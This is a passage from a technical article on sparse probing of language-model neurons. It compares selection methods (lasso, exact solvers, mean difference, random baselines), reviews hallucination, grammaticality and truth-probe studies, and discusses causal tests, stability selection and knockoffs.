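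Many probing problems probably favour best-subset selection. A few neurons can separate some compound words almost perfectly, which corresponds to a high SNR. 10,000 examples are also plenty for finding eight neurons. Probing for properties that a few neurons predict poorly, such as whether a statement is true, is more like the noisy simulations.

Hastie and colleagues measured only prediction and noted that comparing support recovery might give different results. Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys tested recovery in the simulations with 30 relevant columns out of 1,000. When they told the exact method and the lasso to select 30 columns, both found all the relevant ones given enough examples, though the exact method needed somewhat fewer. When they chose the number of columns by validation accuracy instead, the exact method selected about 30, while the lasso kept selecting many irrelevant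 columns however much data it had.

The difference in size was similar on real data, where both methods used the activity of 14,858 genes to distinguish two types of lung cancer in 1,145 patients. With the hinge loss, the exact method selected 30 genes and the lasso selected 172. The exact method correctly ranked pairs of patients with different types 97.5% of the time, and the lasso 97.0%. This shows that a much smaller set of genes can predict equally well, but it doesn't show that the smaller set is the right one, because nobody knows which genes are truly relevant.

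A correct certificate can still make a choice look more definite than it is. In the earlier example of ten near-copies of one neuron and an eleventh independent one, ten different pairs each explain about 99% of the variance. Which pair has the lowest loss in a finite sample depends on chance, and an exact solver certifies only that pair. Liu and Lodi's solver can instead collect every support whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best. This collection is called the Rashomon set, and with a suitable margin it would contain all ten pairs. The eleventh neuron would appear in every pair and each copy in only one, so a researcher could see that the copies are interchangeable.

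## How do the methods compare on language-model neurons?

The examples so far show that every method can fail, but not how often this happens with real activations. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues ran the first broad test, comparing six ways of choosing neurons on more than 100 yes-or-no properties in seven Pythia models, for every $k$ from 1 to 8. Simple rankings did nearly as well as an exact solver. Later studies of other properties found that even random neurons do nearly as well once a probe has a few hundred.

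### Six methods on seven models

The properties included the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, compound words, LaTeX notation and facts about people, such as their occupation. For each model, property and layer, every method chose $k$ neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues then fitted a new logistic probe on those neurons alone. They scored the probes on held-out examples by

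$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

where precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct and recall is the share of positive examples that it finds. The table gives the score for the best layer, averaged over models and properties.

| Method | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=8$ | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
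| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32 s |
| L1 coefficients | 0.818 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 s |
| Exact solver | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53 s |

The L1 method ranks neurons by their coefficients in a single L1-penalised probe, which can select different neurons than following the lasso path until it has $k$ neurons. The table doesn't cover forward selection or adaptive thresholding.

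No method is always best, as Gurnee and colleagues write. Their other claim, that the top methods are always within 1% of each other, depends on which methods count as "top". The L1 ranking and the exact solver are within 1 percentage point of each other from $k=2$ upwards. But across all five methods that use the labels, the gap between best and worst is 1.4 points at $k=1$ and 2.0 points at $k=8$, and it is 1 point or less only at $k=2$.

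These gaps are small, but they matter more when we compare how many neurons each method needs. The L1 ranking reaches 0.890 with five neurons, while the mean difference needs eight. A researcher who plans to inspect each neuron by hand would have three fewer to inspect with the L1 ranking.

The pattern also fits the methods' known weaknesses with neurons that are near-copies of each other. The mean difference can fill a probe with near-copies, and it gains only 0.058 when the probe grows from one neuron to eight, while the L1 ranking gains 0.088. At $k=1$ the L1 ranking does worst of the five methods, probably because its probe splits weight among similar neurons, so the largest coefficient may not belong to the best single neuron.

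The exact solver won't necessarily rank first in every column, because its guarantee doesn't cover the final probe's performance on new text. It also had fewer neurons to choose from than the other methods.

### What the shortlists excluded

Before running any method, Gurnee and colleagues cut each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences. This kept half of each layer's 2,048 neurons in the smallest model and one in sixteen in the largest. They gave the exact solver only the top 50 neurons and a time limit of 60 seconds, which it often reached for larger $k$, so many of its answers were not proven optimal even among those 50.

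The comparison therefore measures how well the methods choose among neurons with a large mean difference, but not how much this filter worsens the probes. All six methods would have missed the formality neuron from the earlier example, which helps only in combination with other neurons. The close agreement between mutual information and the mean difference is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a neuron with high mutual information and no mean difference would never have reached the shortlist.

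From $k=6$ upwards, the L1 ranking, which chose from 1,024 neurons, beat the exact solver, which chose from 50. The smaller shortlist may have been too short, but the time limit and the ridge penalty could also explain the result, and the experiment doesn't separate the three causes.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest using fast methods to shortlist promising layers and neurons, then an exact method to improve and check the answer. This makes sense if the shortlist is long enough to include the best neurons. Running one of the newer exact solvers on a whole layer would show what the shortlist misses, but neither this study nor the later studies of hallucination and grammaticality described below did this.

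The random baseline is also probably stronger than neurons drawn at random from the whole layer would be. The filter applied to all the experiments, so the random neurons presumably came from the top 1,024 as well. Taking the best layer for each property raises the random score further, since with up to 32 layers one of the draws may well be lucky.

The F1 score expected by chance also depends on the share of positive examples. A probe that labels every example positive scores 0.67 if half the examples are positive and 0.20 if 11% are, and the datasets in this study cover that range. The average of 0.573 for one random neuron could therefore reflect very little information. The improvement from 0.573 to 0.755 with eight random neurons is more informative, because the mix of examples stays the same.

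### Properties that a few neurons can't predict

Results differ greatly between properties, which the averages don't show. Gurnee and colleagues had hoped to find a neuron for falsehood using a dataset of true and false factual statements, but the probe needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy. They suspect that the probe was detecting some sign of an unexpected completion rather than falsehood itself.

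The figure of 1,024 may reflect the experiment's design more than the network. The shortlist also contained 1,024 neurons, so if the usual filter applied here, no probe could use more than that. Accuracy might have kept rising with larger probes.

Particular prefixes and suffixes were not sparse either, although a dense probe detected them fairly accurately. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because a prefix is a property of a single token. The token's input vector already contains this information, so the network has little need for a neuron to compute it.

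The number of neurons a probe needs can also change with model size. In larger models, probes needed fewer neurons to identify programming languages and facts about people, but the number hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words. For some simple properties of the text, probes needed the fewest neurons in the smallest models. This may be because a larger model can divide a broad feature among several specific neurons. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and emphasis in online posts, so a probe for capitals needs all of them.

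### Random neurons as a baseline

A sparse probe's accuracy means little unless we know how accurate a probe on the same number of randomly chosen neurons would be. Much of the recent evidence comes from studies of hallucination, in which a language model gives a fluent but false answer.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted an L1-penalised logistic probe to the MLP neurons of each of six models. They asked the models general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, labelled the answers as correct or incorrect, and measured each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model produced the answer. The probes kept very few neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe selected 0.002% of the neurons, or about nine.

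On TriviaQA, probes on the selected neurons were 70% to 84% accurate, while probes on the same number of random neurons were 56% to 68% accurate. Selection improved accuracy by 14 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. It usually helped on other kinds of questions too. The one exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, where probes on the selected neurons were 43.1% accurate and probes on random neurons were 50.6% accurate.

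Large gains from selection are easiest to get with so few neurons. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, varied the number of neurons in a study of medical questions, using four models, three of them specialised for medicine, and about 21,000 answers per model. In each model they chose the layer that best predicted hallucination and recorded its neurons' activations at the last token of the prompt.

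They measured each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. They ranked neurons by the AUROC of each neuron alone and compared the top $k$ with $k$ random neurons from the same layer. The ranking helped mainly when the probe used fewer than about 50 neurons. By about 300, random neurons did as well. With 500 random neurons, the AUROC was between 0.763 and 0.859 across the four models, at most 0.007 below the best result for any set.

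A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each neuron's average activation differs slightly between the two classes, and the remaining variation is independent from neuron to neuron. If the difference is $\delta$ standard deviations for each of $k$ neurons, the best linear probe on all of them separates the classes by $\delta\sqrt{k}$ standard deviations. Let $\delta$ be 0.5 for the best neurons and 0.1 for typical ones:

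| Neurons in the probe | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 typical | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 10 best | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| 250 typical | 1.58 | 0.87 |

Selection makes a big difference with ten neurons, but 250 ordinary neurons do as well as the ten best. Neurons in a real network also share some of their noise. Adding neurons can't average out this shared noise, so both curves eventually level off, possibly at the same height.

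### Controlling for the layer

Random neurons from the whole model are a weaker baseline than random neurons from the right layers. If the information is mostly in the upper layers, a method can beat the first kind just by choosing upper layers, even if it chooses neurons within them at random. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, tested for this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each neuron the score

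$$R_j = \big|\,\bar\delta_j^{\text{false}} - \bar\delta_j^{\text{true}}\big| \; \|w_j\| ,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the neuron's final activation minus the input to its nonlinearity, the bars denote averages over prompts that led to false or true answers, and $w_j$ contains the weights through which the neuron adds to the residual stream. This is a mean difference that gives more credit to neurons with a large effect on later layers.

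They ranked the neurons on one dataset of facts, then trained and tested new probes on two others, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The ranking therefore couldn't benefit from chance patterns in the test data. For each of seven probe sizes from 4 to 256 neurons, they drew 250 random sets, each with the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected set.

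On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the average random set in all three models at every size, and the lead was largest for the smallest probes. On TruthfulQA, they led in Mistral for probes of up to 64 neurons and slightly in Llama for probes of up to 128, but never in Qwen. TruthfulQA has so few questions that small differences could be noise.

For much larger probes, selection was worse than chance. Derogar Odolou and colleagues also compared sets with as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, which is about 4,000 in these models. The table shows the AUROC on the dataset used for ranking, measured on examples held out from the ranking:

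| Neurons in the probe | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random, from all layers | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Low scores but high variance | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest scores | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The bottom two rows show that the score does separate useful neurons from useless ones. The random sets still win despite including many low-scoring neurons. A likely reason is that many of the top-ranked neurons are near-copies of one another, while a random set is more varied.

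The choice of layers may also contribute. The ranking selected mostly upper-layer neurons, while the random sets in this table covered all layers. When Derogar Odolou and colleagues limited the ranking to the first half or first three quarters of the layers, the best result improved in five of six combinations of model and test dataset.

### A lasso probe for grammar

Hallucination might be unusual, since it probably has many causes, but Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for grammaticality in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. For each of six models, they then used the lasso to choose coordinates from the hidden states of all layers at once. They call these coordinates neurons, but the coordinates are not the MLP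 neurons that the other studies used.

For each model, they adjusted the L1 penalty until the probe kept about 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.5% of the coordinates. The smallest sets had between 4 and 16 coordinates, and the largest had between about 160 and 750. They refitted each probe with a ridge penalty and compared it with the average of 30 random sets of the same size. The main test used a separate collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself".

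Random coordinates did better than chance, and the lasso's advantage over them grew as the sets got smaller. Even the smallest selected sets worked well. The selected coordinates came from many layers, with more from the last layer than from any other. Selecting them took about eight hours, whereas computing a mean difference would take only one pass over the data.

It is less surprising that random coordinates work well here than for MLP neurons, because we have less reason to expect features to line up with single coordinates of the residual stream. Each layer only adds to that stream, so the same coordinate often has similar values in neighbouring layers. When the lasso is given all the layers at once, it therefore has many near-copies to choose from, and we can't conclude much from which one it picks.

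### Dense probes as a baseline

In the medical study, a probe on the whole layer did worse than a probe on 500 random neurons in every model, even though it had access to all the same information. The full-layer AUROC was between 0.739 and 0.815. Performance peaked at about 300 to 750 neurons and then fell.

The likely cause is overfitting. These layers have 11,008 or 14,336 neurons, and Vankadaru and colleagues trained each probe on about 17,000 examples, so the full probe had nearly as many weights as examples. Using any smaller set of neurons limits overfitting, and a stronger ridge penalty on the full layer might do the same. A sparse probe can therefore beat a dense one even if the representation isn't sparse. The comparison is fair only if researchers tune the dense probe's penalty as carefully as the sparse probe's number of neurons.

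The comparison also depends on the type of dense probe. In the experiments of Derogar Odolou and colleagues, a linear probe on the whole residual stream after the last layer predicted hallucination on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.720 to 0.762, and 16 selected neurons did better. This is not strong evidence for a sparse representation, because a small neural network trained on the same residual stream reached 0.820 to 0.839, so the linear probe was missing much of the available information. The last layer was also not the best one to probe in any of the three models.

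### Many sets are nearly tied

Two methods that reach the same accuracy may have chosen completely different neurons. Gurnee and colleagues tested how well single neurons detect compound words by fitting a separate probe to each of the 100 neurons with the largest mean differences in early layers of Pythia 1B. Usually between one and five neurons stood out, but all of the best 50 had high F1 scores. Fifty neurons form 19,600 sets of three, and many of those sets may be almost equally accurate.

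A test set can't reliably distinguish sets of neurons with such similar accuracies. With 2,000 test examples, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so two sets whose true accuracies differ by a few tenths of a point can easily be ranked in the wrong order. The averages in the first table are more precise because they cover many properties and models, but they compare methods, not individual sets of neurons.

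F1 can also make sets of neurons look more alike than they are because, unlike the logistic loss, it ignores how far each example is from the decision boundary. For compound words, Gurnee and colleagues found that the logistic loss fell steadily as they added neurons, up to a point where it leveled off. They suggest that this point may indicate how many neurons the network uses for the compound. Researchers can therefore compare held-out losses before treating sets that tie on F1 as interchangeable.

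Correlations between neurons are a common source of near-ties. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the L1 selection of Gao and colleagues with stricter labels, using only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. In Gemma-3-4B, the probes for three question datasets selected 22 neurons in total out of 348,160. Nineteen of them had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out.

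Cavus and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with a ridge penalty and kept the 22 neurons with the largest coefficients. Only 3 of them were among the original 22. We would expect this if the selected neurons came from groups of similar neurons, because the two penalties treat such groups differently. But it doesn't prove that neurons within a group are interchangeable. At a correlation of 0.7, one neuron explains only about half of another's variance. A direct test would be to replace each selected neuron with the neuron most correlated with it, refit the probe and check whether accuracy falls.

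The best neurons can also depend on where in the text a researcher records them. When Vankadaru and colleagues compared the top 50 neurons at different token positions, the sets shared an average of zero to three neurons, depending on the model, but the overall pattern of similarities between examples was much the same at each position. A neuron that works at one position may fail at another, so these sets are not strictly ties. Still, a researcher who probed only one position could mistake its 50 neurons for the model's only hallucination neurons.

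Some properties do have a clear set of best units. Blicharz and Grunwald trained sparse probes on BERT to recognise text written by each of six language models. Training selected mostly the same coordinates in different parts of the data. Between 45 and 62 of the 9,216 coordinates recurred in at least 12 of 15 runs, and a probe restricted to these was 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, depending on which model wrote the text.

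## Does an accurate sparse probe identify the neurons a model uses?

An accurate sparse probe doesn't necessarily identify neurons that the model uses. Antverg and Belinkov gave two reasons in 2021. Accuracy depends on the classifier as well as on the neurons, so a good classifier can make a poor choice of neurons look good. And even well-chosen neurons may carry information that the rest of the model doesn't use. To find out whether a model uses a neuron, researchers have to change the neuron's activation and measure how the model's output changes.

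### Separating the neurons from the classifier

Antverg and Belinkov studied multilingual BERT, a language model trained on many languages, and called each of the 768 coordinates of a layer's output a "neuron". They probed for 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense and gender, in nine languages and three layers, which gave 156 settings (combinations of language, attribute and layer). In each setting they compared the mean-difference ranking with two others. The linear ranking orders neurons by coefficient size in a dense linear probe, and the Gaussian ranking comes from the greedy search of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues.

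They used the top $k$ coordinates of each ranking, for $k$ up to 150, as input to a linear classifier and a Gaussian classifier. As controls, they also used a random order and each ranking in reverse, starting with the coordinates ranked least relevant.

If accuracy depended only on the quality of the ranking, every ranking would beat the random order, and the random order would beat every reversed ranking, whichever classifier was used. This happened in almost half of the settings. In many others, once there were enough coordinates, the Gaussian classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear classifier did with its own best coordinates. In the remaining settings, the Gaussian classifier did badly, and the linear classifier beat it even with a worse ranking.

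The Gaussian classifier's wins came partly from memorisation. With 150 coordinates, it estimates 11,325 variances and covariances for each value of the attribute, while a linear classifier for a two-valued attribute has 150 weights and a constant. Antverg and Belinkov gave both classifiers random labels for each word, as Hewitt and Liang had done, and found that the Gaussian one learned them better relative to its accuracy on the real task. Memorising helps most with parts of speech, because small groups of words such as pronouns make up much of the data. In most of the part-of-speech settings, the Gaussian classifier won with poor coordinates.

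The classifier's failures came from its Gaussian assumption. Where that assumption fit poorly, the classifier was sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most common value.

A fair comparison of rankings therefore uses the same classifier for all of them. In that comparison, each ranking usually beat the random order, which beat the reversed ranking, so all three methods find informative coordinates. Even the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it used few coordinates, though its own ranking was better when it used many. The mean-difference ranking usually did worse than both.

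When Gurnee and colleagues compared six methods, they avoided this first problem by fitting the same kind of logistic probe to each set of selected neurons. But the comparison measured only how well those neurons predict a label.

### Changing the coordinates

To test which coordinates the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked ones, ran the remaining layers and checked which word the model predicted. A change succeeded if the model predicted a different form of the same word with a different value of the attribute. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" is a success, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" is not. They ran this test in English, Spanish and French.

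Setting coordinates to zero revealed little. In most settings, zeroing about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not affect the predictions. Zeroing more made the model predict mostly common words or punctuation. In some settings, zeroing the lowest-ranked coordinates even worked better than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

Shifting the coordinates towards another value of the attribute worked much better. To change a word from value $z$ to value $z'$, such as from masculine to feminine, they replaced each selected coordinate $h_j$ with

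$$h_j + \alpha_j\,(\mu_{z',j} - \mu_{z,j}),$$

where $\mu_{z,j}$ is the average of coordinate $j$ over words with value $z$. The factor $\alpha_j$ falls from 8 for the top-ranked coordinate to 0 for the lowest-ranked. In layer 2, shifting the 50 Spanish coordinates with the largest mean differences for gender changed the gender of 37% of words while keeping the word itself. Zeroing the same 50 coordinates changed the gender of none.

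The table shows the success rate at the point where shifting more coordinates stopped helping much, with the number of coordinates in brackets. All four rows are for layer 12.

| Attribute | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Mean-difference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
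| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

In this test, the mean-difference ranking had the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 settings, and the linear ranking had the highest in the other 5. The Gaussian ranking, which was the best at choosing small sets for prediction, never came first. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same, and that the mean-difference ranking tends to choose coordinates that the model uses.

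The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the test favours the mean-difference ranking. The shift is proportional to the difference between class averages, and this ranking selects the coordinates where that difference is largest, so it tends to change the activations more than the other rankings for the same number of coordinates. The mean-difference ranking also caused more unwanted errors. A fairer test would shift the activations by the same total distance for every ranking. The result was also less clear in a second multilingual model, XLM-R, where the mean-difference ranking came first in 11 settings, the linear ranking in 8, and the two tied in 5.

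### Switching off single neurons

Gurnee and colleagues tested some of the neurons that their 1-sparse probes had found. They fixed a neuron's activation at zero throughout a text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Zero is a more natural value here than in BERT's layer outputs, because an inactive MLP neuron's activation is close to zero.

In the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, switching off one French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and barely changed the loss on other languages. This is good evidence that the model uses the neuron for French. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, switching off one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. That model has about 43 times as many neurons, so each may matter less.

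Gurnee and colleagues gave the models a few worked examples and asked them to classify people by gender, occupation or whether they were alive. Removing a single neuron that predicted one of these facts hardly affected the answers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that an earlier part of the model may already have computed the fact, so that the neuron only responds to it. Alternatively, several neurons may do the same job, so that the others make up for the missing one.

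These explanations have opposite implications for whether the model uses the neuron, and switching off one neuron at a time can't distinguish them. Switching off a whole group might, but a sparse probe often selects only one neuron from such a group. Gurnee and colleagues recommend pruning repeatedly to find the rest. Researchers can remove the selected neurons from the candidates, fit a new probe and repeat until accuracy falls.

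Another way to study a neuron's role is to calculate its direct effect on the output by multiplying its output weights by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores. The result shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that activate on sentence-ending punctuation. These neurons raised the probability of most tokens starting with a capital letter and lowered that of most lowercase ones, as we would expect if the model uses them to begin new sentences. This calculation leaves out effects that pass through later layers.

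### Superposition or composition?

When a probe needs several neurons, it can be unclear what each one contributes. For example, five neurons together might identify athletes well even though no single neuron does. Being an athlete might be represented in superposition, with each neuron responding to athletes in general and to many unrelated things. Or it might be a combination of simpler properties, each with its own neuron.

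Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular kinds of athletes, such as baseball players, which suggests that "athlete" is composed of more specific features. We can distinguish this from superposition by checking which neurons are active together. Usually only one neuron is active for a given athlete if each represents one sport, whereas several should be active at once if "athlete" is in superposition.

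This check fails when a property requires several simpler ones to hold. For a living female soccer player, neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer" would all be active together, as neurons in superposition would be. To tell the two cases apart, we have to look at what else activates each neuron. A neuron for "female" should respond to women in general, while a neuron in superposition responds to a mixture of unrelated things.

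| Representation | Active neurons when the property is present | Each neuron as a detector of the property |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Several together | Finds most cases, with many false alarms |
| One of several types, such as athletes | Usually one | Misses most cases, with few false alarms |
| Several properties at once, such as living female soccer players | All of them | Finds most cases, with many false alarms |

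How many false alarms we observe depends on the negative examples. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 on the probing data, where most negative examples were random tokens. On ordinary text, titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were on section headings. The athlete neurons also responded to more than athletes. They responded to words about their sport in general, except for the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to Canada.

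This distinction affects how we should test whether the model uses the neurons. If each sport has its own neuron, switching off the baseball neuron should change the model's answers only about baseball players, so averaging the effect over all athletes would make the neuron look unimportant. If the neurons represent athletes in superposition, switching off one should weaken the signal for every athlete.

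### Changing the probe's answer or the model's

Blicharz and Grunwald also changed activations, but they measured the effect on a probe. They had first used sparse probes to detect text from six language models. For each model, the probes repeatedly selected the same 45 to 62 of BERT's 9,216 coordinates. For the tests that followed, Blicharz and Grunwald used a separate dense probe, trained on all the coordinates, as the detector.

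In the main test, they used a form of activation patching, replacing the selected coordinates of a human-written text with those of an AI-written text on the same kind of subject. They patched all the coordinates selected in each run, which ranged from 53 to 92. In one example, patching 62 coordinates raised the dense probe's probability that a news article was AI-written from 0.7% to 65.4%.

Patching human texts with AI activations changed the probe's answer for only 1.1% to 8.2% of them, depending on which model wrote the AI texts. This was 10 to 16 times the rate for the same number of random coordinates. Patching AI texts with human activations changed 0.7% to 5.7% of the answers. Replacing the selected coordinates with their averages lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six models and by 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere's Command.

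Blicharz and Grunwald describe these results as evidence of a causal role, but the cause and effect are both outside BERT's own computation. They edited stored activations and passed them directly to the probe. BERT never ran on the edited values, so a change in layer 1 couldn't affect layer 2. The probe's score simply changed by

$$\sum_{j\in S} w_j\,\big(x_j^{\text{donor}} - x_j^{\text{target}}\big),$$

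where $w_j$ are the dense probe's weights and $S$ is the set of patched coordinates. Both probes learned from the same texts and labels, so we would expect coordinates chosen by one to matter more than random ones to the other. The small effect of replacing the coordinates with their averages shows that the rest of the hidden state contains much the same information. Neither test shows whether BERT uses these coordinates for anything.

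A better test measures both the probe's output and the model's behaviour. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the hidden state into 16,384 latents. They then ranked the latents twice, once by how closely each latent's direction matched the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in the latent. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

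They then removed latents from the hidden state and ran the rest of the model. Removing 16 latents that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing latents that ranked highly for the probe alone changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe's output, however, shifted by 24% when they removed the probe-only latents and by 5% when they removed the shared ones. A test like the one on BERT would therefore have favoured the probe-only latents, even though removing them changed fewer of the model's answers.

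The researchers chose the shared latents partly for the model's sensitivity to them, so their larger effect on the answers is to be expected. The gap was also smaller when the researchers ranked the latents on one half of the data and tested them on the other, where shared latents changed 12.2% of answers and probe-only latents changed 8.5%. Still, this confirms that a large weight in a probe is weak evidence of a latent's effect on the model. Taking account of how active each latent was worked better. The 16 latents chosen this way changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 most closely aligned with the probe.

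Even if a probe is almost perfectly accurate, changing the activations it reads may not have the intended effect on the model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared dense probes on Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that process both images and text. The probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of both models. Changing activations along a single direction had the intended effect in Chameleon-7B, but changing 16 directions at once had no selective effect in BAGEL.

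### What repeated selection shows

Blicharz and Grunwald's selections were very consistent across runs. They measured the overlap between two selections as the number of coordinates in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap between runs averaged 0.67 to 0.76, compared with less than 0.01 for random sets. Two sets of 70 coordinates with an overlap of 0.7 share about 58.

Part of this consistency comes from the overlap in training texts between runs. The 15 runs were three rounds of five-fold cross-validation, so each run trained on four fifths of the texts. Two runs in the same round share three quarters of their training texts, and runs in different rounds share about four fifths on average.

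Blicharz and Grunwald also chose the strength of the penalty to make the selections consistent. They tried six strengths and six dataset sizes. Among the combinations that selected at least 50 coordinates, they chose the one with the highest overlap for the least consistent of the six language models. With a penalty one tenth as strong and the same 7,500 texts, the overlap would have been 0.44 to 0.54. An overlap of 0.7 is therefore the best case they found for this method and dataset, not a fixed property of BERT.

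Even perfect consistency would show only that a method's choice doesn't depend on which examples were sampled. With enough data, the lasso selects the decoy from the three-neuron example every time, because the decoy does correlate with the target.

A different method can select different coordinates just as consistently. When Blicharz and Grunwald scored each coordinate on its own, they selected 86 coordinates for text by GPT-2, compared with 85 using the L1 penalty, but only about 15 were in both sets. The selection also depended on the data, as the recurring coordinates for text by GPT-2 and text by GPT-4 had none in common. To find out whether a selection is more than a product of one method and dataset, a researcher can learn more by changing the method and dataset than by resampling the same texts.

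Inconsistent selection doesn't show that neurons are irrelevant either. If ten near-copies of a neuron are equally useful and a method picks one at random in each run, each copy will appear in about a tenth of the runs. A rule that keeps only neurons selected in at least 80% of runs would discard all ten, even though every run selected one of them.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned repeated selection into a method with a formal guarantee. It works with the lasso, forward selection or any other selection method:

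1. Draw a random half of the examples.
2. Run the selection method on that half.
3. Repeat many times, and keep the neurons selected in at least a fraction $\pi$ of the runs.

If $V$ is the number of irrelevant neurons that remain, $d$ is the total number of neurons and $q$ is the average number selected in each run, then for $\pi$ above one half,

$$\mathbb{E}[V] \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{d}.$$

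With 16,384 neurons, $q = 50$ selected per run and $\pi = 0.9$, the expected number of false selections is at most 0.19. The bound grows with the square of $q$, so it is more useful for methods that select few neurons per run.

The guarantee assumes that the selection method does at least as well as random guessing, which is a weak requirement. It also assumes exchangeability, which is much stronger and implies that every irrelevant neuron is equally likely to be selected. A decoy violates exchangeability because its correlation with the relevant neurons makes it far more likely to be selected than other irrelevant neurons.

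Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions. They split the data into two halves, run the method on each half, and repeat with new splits. Their bound covers neurons that the method rarely selects, whether or not those neurons are relevant. For example, a method might select 50 of 1,000 neurons on average, and we might keep those it selects in at least 60% of runs. On average, the neurons we keep would then include at most a quarter as many with below-average selection probability as a single run would select. The bound doesn't cover a decoy that the method selects in every run, because its selection probability is high.

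Varying the penalty as well as the examples can help with decoys. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised lasso gives each variable a randomly varied penalty in each run. They prove that it can find the right variables even when the lasso's conditions fail. In the three-neuron example, suppose that each neuron's penalty is either normal or five times as heavy, with equal probability. When the overall penalty is weak, the randomised lasso selects neurons 1 and 2 every time. It leaves out the decoy if the decoy's penalty is heavy and at least one of the others is normal, so it selects the decoy in only five of the eight possible cases. Keeping only the neurons selected in at least 90% of runs then leaves the correct pair.

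Meinshausen and Bühlmann also tested their methods on data about vitamin production in bacteria, with 115 samples and 4,088 genes. They left six genes unchanged and shuffled the values of the rest between samples, which made those genes irrelevant. The lasso with the penalty chosen by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled, and with the randomised lasso all six unshuffled genes stood out before any shuffled one.

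For near-copies, they suggest counting how often the method selects at least one member of a group. In the example of ten near-copies, the group would score 100%. The researcher has to define the groups first, for instance by grouping strongly correlated neurons.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs offer a guarantee that does cover decoys. For each neuron $x_j$, the researcher generates an artificial column called a knockoff, $\tilde x_j$. Swapping any set of neurons with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, so $\tilde x_j$ has the same correlations with the other neurons as $x_j$ does. But the researcher doesn't use the labels to generate the knockoffs, so they contain no information about the labels beyond what the real neurons provide.

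The next step is to fit one probe to the neurons and knockoffs together and compare the sizes of their coefficients:

$$W_j = |w_j| - |\tilde w_j| .$$

If a neuron adds nothing to what the other neurons reveal about the label, the probe has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff. $W_j$ is then equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive scores are due to chance. To limit the average share of false selections to $q$ (here a proportion), the method selects all neurons with $W_j \ge t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold for which

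$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\max\big(1,\ \#\{j : W_j \ge t\}\big)} \le q .$$

For example, if 50 neurons score at least $t$ and 4 score $-t$ or less, the ratio is 5/50, or 10%.

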